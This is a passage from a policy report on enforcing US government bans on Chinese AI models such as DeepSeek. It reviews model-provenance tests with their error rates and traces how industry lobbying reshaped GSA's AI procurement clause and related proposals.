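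*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) does something close to this for merged models. It takes a sample of weights from fixed positions in each model as a fingerprint. Most merging methods combine the parents' weights in nearly fixed proportions, so the merged model's fingerprint combines the parents' fingerprints in the same proportions. *modelDNA* solves for the proportions that fit best and add up to one. In the earlier example of a merge between a fine-tuned Llama and a DeepSeek model, it would estimate λ, DeepSeek's share. On one merge with a published recipe, its estimates came within 0.011 of the true shares. If that accuracy carried over to other merges, an inspector could tell a 30 percent share from a 25 percent share, but not a 1 percent share from none. The method has a short record and a public collection of only 55 models, and it works only if the inspector's collection includes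 the right parents.

A ban based on origin may also cover a model that a prohibited developer trained from scratch and someone else sells under a new name. Such a model would have no shared weights linking it to the developer's published models. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied over 110 pairs of models, including pairs from the same series, such as the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They calculated the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer, then measured how closely the two models' profiles of these values, from first layer to last, correlated.

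Three older fingerprinting methods recognized models with a common base but had trouble distinguishing models in the same series from unrelated models. One did worse than chance, and another could not compare models with different numbers of layers. The profiles separated the groups much better. I would still treat a profile match as a lead rather than proof, because two companies that follow similar training recipes might produce similar profiles.

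### Traces of the training order

The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues needs the suspect model's output probabilities but not its weights. Language models retain examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their training data into a random order, so a model that someone else trained should show no trace of that order. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run.

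The tester takes a large sample of passages from the developer's training data, each with its position t in the training run. For every passage x, the tester computes

log μ(x) − log μ₀(x),

where μ(x) is the probability that the suspect gives the passage and μ₀(x) is the probability from an unrelated reference model. Subtracting the reference removes much of the difference between easy and difficult text. The statistic is the rank correlation between these values and t. If it is reliably above zero, the suspect remembers the later passages better, as only a copy or descendant of the developer's model should.

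The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many passages. If the correlation is 0.01, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in six with 10,000 passages and about one time in 1,300 with 100,000. With a million passages, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

The researchers tested 41 fine-tuned versions of two families of research models, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. They used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and between 1 million and 5 million for OLMo. Apart from the six exceptions mentioned earlier, the p-value was at most one in 100 million. The three clearest misses were among the smallest models, and all three had become much worse at predicting general text. The trace can survive much further training. One OLMo model was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the passages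 in the sample, and the test still gave a p-value below 0.0001, although it required 256 million tokens of queries.

The test also revealed a labelling mistake. A Pythia model that many researchers use is documented as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test matched it to the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

An inspector would value the test's control over false positives most. If the developer shuffled its data, an independent model has a 1 percent chance of a p-value below 0.01, whatever data it was trained on. The inspector can therefore choose the false positive rate in advance and make it extremely small by requiring a smaller p-value.

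Testing a commercial interface would be affordable, but the supplier would surely notice the number of requests. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical test would cost $179.20 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. That covers 56 million requests, seven for each of 8 million short passages. If the interface returns only text, the tester can ask for the next token after each passage and record whether it is correct. On a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, one request for each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016.

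Researchers have also tried to identify a model from text it had already written, without querying it. One method counts short phrases that the text shares with different stages of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. In another method, the tester repeats the last part of the developer's training on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model fits the text unusually well. This method needed only a few hundred tokens in experiments with toy models of 3 million weights. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the results varied widely between trials.

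All of these methods would be hard to use in enforcing a ban on DeepSeek, because the tester must know what the developer trained on and in what order, and DeepSeek has not published that. A developer that a government has already banned has little reason to help the tester, unlike a GM crop company seeking European approval. The methods would be more useful to American developers. Meta, for example, could use them to check a vendor's claim that a product derives from Llama, without requiring the vendor to reveal its weights.

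### Matching the next token

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only text from the suspect and no training data. They give the suspect and its possible parent the same short, random prompts and record the first token each model produces. They choose prompts with no obvious continuation, since almost any model would finish a famous quotation the same way. The statistic is the share of T prompts on which the two models agree:

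μ = (number of matching tokens) / T

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the share is weak evidence by itself. The researchers compare the suspect with a set of control models that are not its parents. For each control, they test the hypothesis that the suspect agrees with its possible parent no more often than with that control. They report a match only if they can reject the hypothesis for every control. Because more comparisons make a chance rejection more likely, they also tighten the threshold. With m controls, the kth smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/(m − k + 1).

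Suppose the suspect agrees with DeepSeek's model on 62 percent of prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 55 percent. With 200 prompts, the p-value for that control is about 0.08, so the tester can't report a match. With 1,000 prompts, it falls to about 0.0007, which is low enough for all ten comparisons.

The researchers used over 600 models from Hugging Face in two groups. Each model had between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Precision in the table is the share of reported matches that were correct.

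| Prompts per model | Models of 1 to 4 billion weights | Models under 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Precision 100%, recall 81% | Precision 95%, recall 56% |
| 1,000 | Precision 99%, recall 86% | Precision 94%, recall 68% |
| 2,000 | Precision 98%, recall 89% | Precision 92%, recall 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 percent and recall was 80 to 90 percent. The team reached the same range with only 500 prompts by choosing more revealing ones. The experiments in the table required the tester to find the parent among all the candidates. Precision rose to nearly 100 percent when the tester already suspected a particular parent.

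More prompts improve recall but lower precision, because a larger sample also picks up weaker similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 percent in the group of larger models and below 10 percent in the other group, which included specialized models for medicine and programming. A coding model agrees with another coding model more often than with a general chatbot, so an inspector who used only chatbots as controls could accuse an innocent vendor.

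Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two unrelated Pythia models resembled each other. The same organization had trained them separately on nearly the same data. The two models chose the same token 79.8 percent of the time, while one of them matched its own fine-tuned version only 77.1 percent of the time. Under the rules of Nikolić and colleagues, the two would count as parent and child, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from text that both models had probably seen in training, which may have made the match unusually high. But companies train on largely the same public web pages, so the problem could easily arise in practice.

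### Shared wrong answers

To test whether a suspect model derives from a source model, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for multiple-choice questions that the source gets wrong in a distinctive way, then checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers. Correct answers would be little help, since competent models share them. The method adapts an idea from scholars of medieval manuscripts, who work out which copy came from which by looking for shared copying errors.

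To build the list of questions for a source model, the researchers start with 3,000 questions from a standard test of academic knowledge. They put each question to the model four times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and keep it only if the model picks the same wrong option at least three times. They also drop a question if an unrelated model often picks that option. They rank the remaining questions by how strongly the source model prefers its wrong answer and how rarely the unrelated model shares it, and keep the best 40. This stage requires the source model's output probabilities, which anyone can compute from published weights.

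The suspect only has to return text. The tester asks the 40 questions in all four orders and calculates

A = (answers that match the source's wrong answer) / 160.

A higher A is stronger evidence that the two models are related. Before the scored questions, the tester tries six question formats on 100 other questions to find one that the suspect answers clearly, which adds up to 600 queries. Checking one suspect took 38 seconds on the researchers' equipment.

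The researchers tested Stemma on 770 pairs, 98 of them related, drawn from 56 public models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights. They set the threshold so that no more than 1 percent of the 672 unrelated pairs, or at most 6, raised a flag. At that threshold, Stemma caught 86 of the related pairs (87.8 percent). The false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on so few cases, and the true rate could well be twice as high. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same pairs they used to measure performance, whereas an agency would have to set it before testing a product.

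Zhang and colleagues tried next-token matching on the same pairs, and it caught only 19.4 percent at the same false positive rate. They left out the control models that Nikolić and colleagues rely on, so this was not a full trial of the method. Most of the gap arose because chat products wrap a question in extra text that the user doesn't see, which can change the next token. When the researchers removed the extra text from every model, next-token matching caught 81.6 percent and Stemma 89.8 percent. An inspector who tests a finished product usually can't remove this text.

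### How the tests cope with finished products

Zhang and colleagues also changed how a model was set up without changing its weights. They added system prompts (standing instructions from the vendor), asked for step-by-step reasoning, inserted retrieved documents and varied the randomness of the answers. Stemma caught 93.5 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false positive rate. These suspects were easier to detect than those in the main experiment because none had been further fine-tuned or merged. The longest system prompt had about 100 words, while a commercial vendor's may be many pages long.

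A product may also refuse to answer the questions. The Treasury's taxpayer chatbot might decline to discuss astronomy, and Stemma counts an unusable answer as a mismatch. A product could therefore look unrelated to DeepSeek's model only because it is limited to one subject.

There is less evidence that merged models can be detected from their text than from their weights. The Stemma experiment included one merged model in each of its seven model families, but its overall figure of 87.8 percent combines merged models with fine-tuned and quantized ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues included some models that average several fine-tuned versions of one base, which are easier to detect than a merge in which the banned model contributes only a small share.

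None of these experiments shows that a test can identify a distilled model's teacher. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they began from different random weights, even if one was trained on the other's answers. In the Stemma experiment, the correct match for a distilled model is the base model whose weights it inherited, so the researchers counted one suspect, a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers, as a relative of Mistral. To ban distilled models, an agency would have to rely on training records. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that doesn't require two models to share weights, but presents its matches as hypotheses for closer study.

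Services that route requests between several models are even harder to test, and the Stemma experiments did not include any. In one example from the paper, a related model matched the source's answer on 39 of 40 selected questions, and an unrelated model matched on 10. If a product sent half its requests to each, it would match on about 25. If it sent one request in ten to the related model, it would match on about 13, which is hard to distinguish from 10. A backup model that handled one request in a hundred would be practically undetectable. Many companies also choose a model according to the task, as DoorDash does, so quiz questions might never reach the model that writes the code. With access to the servers, an inspector could test each model separately.

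The table compares the main tests.

| Test | Access to the suspect | Largest model tried | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, same architecture | Full weights | 70 billion weights | Found all 69 related pairs, with exact p-values |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probabilities, or text with more uncertainty | 12 billion | P-value of at most one in 100 million in all but six of 41 cases |
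| Nikolić and colleagues | Text | 4 billion | 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text | 14 billion | 87.8% recall at a 1% false positive rate |

The largest model in the table is still far smaller than Kimi K2.5. Bigger models may be easier to identify in some ways, since Kuditipudi and colleagues found that they memorize more of their training data. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek's R1 also differ from Llama in that they use only part of their weights for each token. An agency would need to try these tests on models of that size and design before relying on any of them.

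Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that the supplier isn't trying to hide the model's origin. Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption in their test for models with the same architecture, but they designed their test for models with different architectures to withstand some deliberate changes. Deliberate concealment can reduce the share of banned models that any of these tests detects, so the published detection rates probably overstate how often the tests would catch a determined supplier.

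### Why a flag does not prove a violation

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if few products contain banned weights. In a hypothetical example, an agency tests 10,000 products using a test with 85 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, both close to Stemma's laboratory results.

| | If 5% of products contain banned weights | If 0.5% do |
|---|---|---|
| Products with banned weights | 500 | 50 |
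| Correct flags | 425 | About 43 |
| Missed products | 75 | About 7 |
| Clean products wrongly flagged | 95 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 70% |

The test is the same in both columns. Only the share of products with banned weights differs. If that share is π, recall is R and the false positive rate is f, the share of flags that are correct is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

Nobody knows what share (π) of the products agencies buy contains banned models. If the ban works, π will fall because honest vendors will replace their models, and a larger share of the remaining flags will be wrong. The vendors who kept the banned models would probably be the hardest to catch, so recall would fall too.

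For the same reason, the test would have much lower precision in government purchasing than Nikolić and colleagues report. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of 531 models were derived from another, but prohibited weights would be far rarer among the products an agency checks.

A longer list of banned models would lead an agency to falsely flag more products. If it compared each product with 25 banned models, the number of Chinese model families at DoorDash, and each comparison had an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, it would flag about 22 percent of clean products. That is more than 2,000 out of 9,500. The agency could compensate with a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more products that contain banned weights.

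Suppose the agency wanted no more than 5 percent of its flags to be wrong when 0.5 percent of products contained banned weights. At 85 percent recall, it could falsely flag only about one in 4,400 clean products. Demonstrating this rate with reasonable confidence would take about 13,000 unrelated pairs with no false alarms, and the Stemma experiment had 672.

Even under zero tolerance, the agency must establish that a product contains some banned material. A flag from a text-based test is a good reason to open an inquiry. The agency can then ask the vendor for its training records and for access to the weights, and use a test with a much lower false positive rate. A second text-based test would be less useful, because both tests may make the same mistake if two models resemble each other only because they learned from similar data. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma scores as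 the sole basis for enforcement.

A flag may also change a contractor's legal position. Its reasonable inquiry would then cover the result, and ignoring it could look like reckless disregard, even though the vendor may well be innocent. A clean result offers limited protection. In the first column of the table, 75 products with banned weights passed the test, so a contractor could not honestly certify a "verified absence" based on a pass.

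If a flagged vendor refuses to show its weights, the agency still has no proof of a violation. The agency can generally decline to buy the product, since a buyer may insist on evidence of origin before signing a contract. To fine the vendor or accuse it of fraud, the government would need evidence from the weights, the training records or someone who worked on the model.

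## How strict bans fare under industry lobbying

Provenance tests are useful to an agency only while a ban is in force and covers the products the agency buys. Companies that sell to the government or build on Chinese models often have reasons to oppose such a ban, and they get several chances to change it. A strict ban withstands their lobbying if the government adopts the text, keeps the scope it first proposed, grants few exceptions and punishes violations. Many bans meet only some of these conditions. Section 889 kept its scope against Huawei equipment and allowed only temporary waivers, but it led to few public penalties. The EU narrowed its ban on unapproved crops when it began to tolerate up to 0.1 percent of such a crop in animal feed.

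### The first draft of the GSA clause

A clause in the General Services Administration's (GSA) standard contracts affects many sellers. Jenner & Block reported that the agency published a draft clause on AI on March 6, 2026, and gave companies two weeks to comment. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to "use only American AI Systems" and prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

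The draft ban was much broader than the order against DeepSeek. It would have excluded models from the French company Mistral as well as Alibaba's Qwen. The draft also had no waiver. The parties to an individual order could renegotiate the terms on data rights, privacy, data export and model updates, but not the ban. Contractors had to disclose every AI system they used within 30 days of winning a contract, and they were responsible for their suppliers' compliance.

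A contractor that broke the ban on foreign components would have faced only the ordinary remedies, such as losing the contract. GSA would have made contractors pay for removing a system only if an agency ended the contract because the AI was ideologically biased. GSA also didn't explain how to establish where a component came from.

GSA then delayed the rollout and extended the comment period to April 3, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Three trade groups used the extra time to criticize the ban. TechNet, a technology industry group, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) that White House purchasing policy directs agencies to "maximize" their use of American AI, which is much weaker than forbidding everything else. It suggested restricting AI that foreign adversaries develop, control, host or materially influence.

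In *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called for a clearer definition of American AI and a tiered rule with waivers. It also wanted GSA to exempt ordinary products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that sellers have little or no ability to verify where open-source models were developed. It proposed looking instead at who controls a model and where its weights are hosted. If "controls" means running the copy, an American company running Qwen, a Chinese model, on a server in Virginia would pass. The proposal would then have replaced a test of where a model was developed with a test of where it is hosted.

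### From a ban to a preference

GSA published a second draft of its AI contract clause on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares it with the first. The new draft required contractors to "maximize" their use of language models that American companies develop, manage and operate. It allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, if these brought no security risk or foreign control. GSA limited the clause to language models that process government data and exempted models embedded in common commercial products.

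Law firms described the remaining restriction on adversary countries differently. Holland & Knight (2026) lists freedom from an adversary government's control among the criteria that contractors must maximize, while Parker Poe (2026) presents it as a requirement for every language model. A contractor could still use some Qwen models under the first reading, after making a serious effort to find American ones, but none under the second.

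The June draft also stated that contractors did not have to disclose model weights, so an agency would have had to negotiate separately for access to them. That access gives the strongest evidence of a model's descent.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to a duty to exercise due diligence over everyone who develops or operates a model. It argued that a contractor that only uses a commercial model can't see the model's training data or architecture. It also asked whether the "incidental" exception covered open-weight models with foreign contributors. BSA, which represents business software companies, likewise objected to duties that only a model's developer could carry out.

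Nvidia wanted the clause to follow government data through the supply chain. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that don't host services from the flow-down duties. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

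GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, the day DHS released its DeepSeek order. The clause is a "deviation", a policy that GSA can use before it completes formal rulemaking. According to Mondaq (2026), it applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It doesn't cover a contractor's own back-office use.

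| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause | Who had sought a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | "Maximize" American models | "Maximize" kept | TechNet, which cited the White House wording |
| Where the clause applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | Where a language model processes government data | Where the model is a material feature of the purchase | U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Coalition |
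| Vetting suppliers | Contractor responsible for their compliance | Due diligence over four kinds of company | Best efforts at due diligence on subcontractors | The Coalition |
| Terms passed to suppliers | No separate terms | Four sets, one for each role | Only for subcontractors that handle government data | Nvidia |
| Reporting a breach of the clause | No general duty | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material breaches actually known, within 72 hours | The Coalition |

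The Coalition got less than it wanted on vetting. It had asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" when a contractor needs information from a model's provider. American lawyers often treat "best efforts" as more demanding, though courts don't apply it uniformly.

The final clause also eases the duties for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Will reports that contractors need not pass the terms on foreign control down the supply chain for these models, but must do so for open-weight models. DeepSeek's models, Qwen and Kimi are open-weight because their developers have not published the training data. A contractor would therefore have to pass the terms to an American host that ran Qwen for it, but not to one that ran OLMo, a fully open research model.

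### Whether companies weakened the rule or repaired it

These changes may have come about because industry talked GSA out of a workable ban, or because the comments showed that nobody could have followed it. Much in the March text supports the second explanation. GSA had not defined "component", and a contracting officer who read the text literally could have rejected many American models as having a foreign component because they run on Nvidia processors made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. A seller could also hardly certify the origin of every open-source library in its software.

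The comments justified narrowing the ban, but its unworkable scope doesn't explain why GSA dropped the prohibition itself. GSA could have removed allied countries and ordinary software from the draft and kept a flat ban on models from adversary companies, which was the easiest part to enforce and close to what TechNet had suggested. Under the "maximize" wording, an agency that finds Qwen in a product must show that the contractor could have used more American AI. The contractor can reply that the American models cost too much or worked less well, and GSA has set no figure for resolving the dispute.

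"Maximize" was already White House policy, so GSA's lawyers may have been bringing the clause into line with it rather than responding to lobbying.

Companies also lost some arguments. In both rounds, the trade groups opposed the rule that the clause overrides a supplier's commercial terms, but GSA kept it. The final clause also lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. This power could be the most useful sanction against a suspected Chinese model, since an agency could switch the product off without first proving where the weights came from.

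In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with David Moss, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter sets a demanding test for regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves an industry at the public's expense. A researcher must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and worked for this result. The companies' efforts are easy to show here because they published their requests, but the loss to the public is much harder to establish. Americans gained little from a ban on French models and Taiwanese chips, but they may have gained something from a firm rule against models built under an adversary government's control.

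Three kinds of evidence would help decide between the explanations. First, GSA could ask 100 sellers to name the base model and developer behind every language model they supply. If 95 could within 30 days, a ban on adversary developers was probably workable, and the objection about tracing would look self-serving. If only 40 could, the objection was sound. DoorDash's list of 25 Chinese model families suggests that a large company can produce such an inventory, although it did so for a congressional inquiry.

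Records of private meetings between March and June would show who proposed "maximize" and whether officials already doubted the ban. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so a researcher might have to request these records under the Freedom of Information Act.

The DeepSeek order offers a third check, because contractors now have to report DeepSeek products they find in their civilian work. If the companies that called tracing impossible in April can confidently tell agencies which of their products derive from DeepSeek, their earlier claim was exaggerated.

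### Four restrictions that officials blocked

Opponents of a ban don't always need a comment period. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, from July 2026, describes four earlier attempts to restrict Chinese models that never became public proposals:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.
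- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory about the threat from Chinese AI labs, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply chain powers against Chinese open-source models.

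Axios writes that officials worried about stifling innovation stopped all four proposals. At least three date from 2025. The executive order would have come close to a ban, because no test can certify that a model has no hidden trigger, and few hosts would accept unlimited liability for one. The effect of the Entity List is less certain. Axios' source thought a listing would bar Americans from access without a license, but the list mainly controls what Americans can send to a listed company, and the weights were already on other people's machines.

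Each attempt failed at the first point, adoption, and left no public draft or comment. The account relies on anonymous sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered Axios' questions. It doesn't show that companies lobbied against the restrictions. One source instead described lobbying for restrictions, with leading AI labs or their allies proposing a ban on open-source models every three to five months. The source did not name the labs.

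New officials can revive a blocked idea. Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House advisers Axios names as influential, had left by July. In September the National Security Agency joined the public advisory that accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, though the advisory concerned copying, not the danger of using the companies' models.

### The letters of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that July revived talk of a ban, and two groups of companies published letters against restrictions in the same week. A group of startups wrote first, on July 22, through the newly formed Little Tech Association. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a government ban on Chinese models would make hundreds of companies collapse at once and force the survivors to pay more to developers such as Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*.

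His forecast is probably too gloomy, since some startups could switch to American open-weight models. But Axios describes powerful American alternatives as limited, and small companies have less time and money to switch than DoorDash does.

Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports that the startups would let federal agencies set stricter requirements for adversary-controlled models in government systems and critical infrastructure. But they said that hosting a model in the United States, or fine-tuning public weights, should not by itself trigger those requirements. Under that condition, an agency could refuse DeepSeek's own service but would need a further reason to refuse an American product built on DeepSeek's weights.

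Nvidia and Microsoft led the second letter, dated July 24, which Fortune (2026) describes as a call to promote open-weight models for the sake of American leadership. It had 25 signatories at first (Lichtenberg, 2026) and 235 by August 2, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes closed models are safe, but it doesn't address a backdoor that a developer plants before publishing the weights.

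A company could sign this letter and still favor a ban on Chinese models, because American developers publish open weights too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the companies' support was genuine.

A White House official called the reports of a ban baseless speculation. Sing Tao Headline's *美近200初创联署致函特朗普 吁勿全面封杀中国AI模型 警告恐致数百公司倒闭* (2026) cites Politico's sources as saying that senior officials had discussed the issue but had not seriously studied a complete ban. Only days earlier, Axios had reported growing momentum for such a ban. Both the Politico and Axios accounts come from unnamed people, who may have wanted to encourage or discourage the idea.

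### Who would gain from a ban

American developers of closed models would gain most directly from a ban on private use, because it would remove their cheapest competitors. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and cheap models benefit the startups that investors like him fund.

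The closed developers have not taken a common position. Google and OpenAI joined the large companies' letter within days, while Anthropic had not signed by July 27, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic would benefit commercially if customers left the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude. However, its accusation isn't a request to ban their models, and not signing the letter is weak evidence that it wants a ban.

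Other companies have interests on both sides. Nvidia and Meta publish open-weight models that could replace Chinese ones, so a ban might bring them users. But Nvidia also sells more processors when thousands of companies run their own models, according to The State of AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to Chinese models and would lose some of that business.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. By their reasoning, a ban on Chinese models should have been easy to obtain, because a few rich developers would share the gains while the losses would be spread across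 thousands of users.

Yet all four attempts failed, even though AI labs or their allies had reportedly been asking for restrictions. Part of the reason may be that the costs are more concentrated than they look. At the late-2025 prices given earlier, a startup that uses 10 billion tokens a month would pay at least $25,000 more each month for a closed American model than for a Chinese one. That adds up to at least $300,000 a year, which is enough to make a small company join an association. Some of the world's largest companies also sided with the startups.

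In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson expected organized groups to fight each other when a rule benefits some and burdens others, with neither side able to count on winning. His account fits the struggle over private use better than Stigler's does.

Olson's argument fits the GSA clause well. Each seller had contracts at stake, while any gain in security would have been spread across the public. The sellers' associations wrote detailed objections to the ban. Civil liberties groups also took part, but Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that one of their main concerns was the language on "unbiased AI". The strongest advocates of a ban on Chinese models, such as Senator Cotton and the two House chairmen, were in Congress.

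In a statistical study, *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that American agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters had requested, with no similar effect for other commenters. This doesn't prove capture, because companies know more than most people about which parts of a draft rule would fail in practice.

### Disclosure instead of a ban

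In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to the story, which The Straits Times ran as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

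If the report is right, lobbying can weaken a rule before anyone has written it. Officials expected American companies and one other opponent to resist a ban, so they looked for something milder.

A disclosure rule would still be of some use to an enforcer because it would supply part of an inventory of Chinese models, which download counts and spending figures can't provide. It would embarrass Airbnb less than a company like Cursor, whose customers had not known what they were using. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses Chinese ones only through approved American service providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

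Like the proposed AI bill of materials, the rule would depend on what suppliers disclosed and could put honest companies at a disadvantage.

### Why the DeepSeek orders kept their reach

The three DeepSeek orders did much better than GSA's draft. The table compares the broadest of them, the civilian order, with four other measures.

| Measure | Target | Legal basis | Public comment first | Result |
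|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian DeepSeek order | One Chinese company | Existing law allowed it | No | Adopted with a wide reach |
| Entity List plan | Several Chinese developers | Existing law allowed it | No | Blocked |
| GSA's March draft | Every foreign supplier | Purchasing powers, but the ban exceeded White House policy | Yes | Replaced by a preference |
| Section 889 | Five Chinese companies | Congress required it | Little time before Part B began | Adopted, with temporary waivers |
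| Anthropic designation under the supply chain act | One American company | Appeals court upheld it | No | In force for defense work |

Naming one company made the DeepSeek order easier to write. DHS didn't have to define "foreign" or "component", and sellers of French or Canadian models had no reason to object. But officials stopped the Entity List plan even though it also concerned named Chinese companies and existing law gave them the power to act.

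The lack of a comment stage can't be the whole explanation either, since the Entity List plan also lacked one. But skipping that stage probably helped preserve the order's wording, and with it both the order's reach and its mistakes. If DHS had asked for comments, some vendor would surely have questioned the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" or the mismatch between the removal and purchase clauses.

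DeepSeek had few American defenders, which seems to have mattered more. The order leaves private companies free to use the model, and several agencies had restricted it since early 2025, so there was probably little federal use left to protect. Even the startups had accepted stricter rules for government systems. The Entity List plan, by contrast, would have threatened companies that used Chinese models in their private business.

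Anthropic, a target with a domestic base, could not stop the designation by commenting on a draft, but it went to court, and a judge struck down the separate ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. DeepSeek may challenge its order too, though it has fewer American customers and allies to support it.

Section 889 complicates this explanation. Many American contractors opposed it, but Part B still took effect on schedule. Congress had required that ban, so agencies couldn't turn it into a preference the way GSA did with its own draft. A ban may therefore keep its scope either because few domestic companies bear the cost or because the law gives officials no choice. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since they differ in several ways.

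The DeepSeek order has so far passed only the first two points, adoption and scope. It has been public since October 19, too short a time to judge how freely officials will grant exceptions or whether they will punish violations. It also covers only one company, so it would not have prevented a US government website from using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, as Reuters reported in September.
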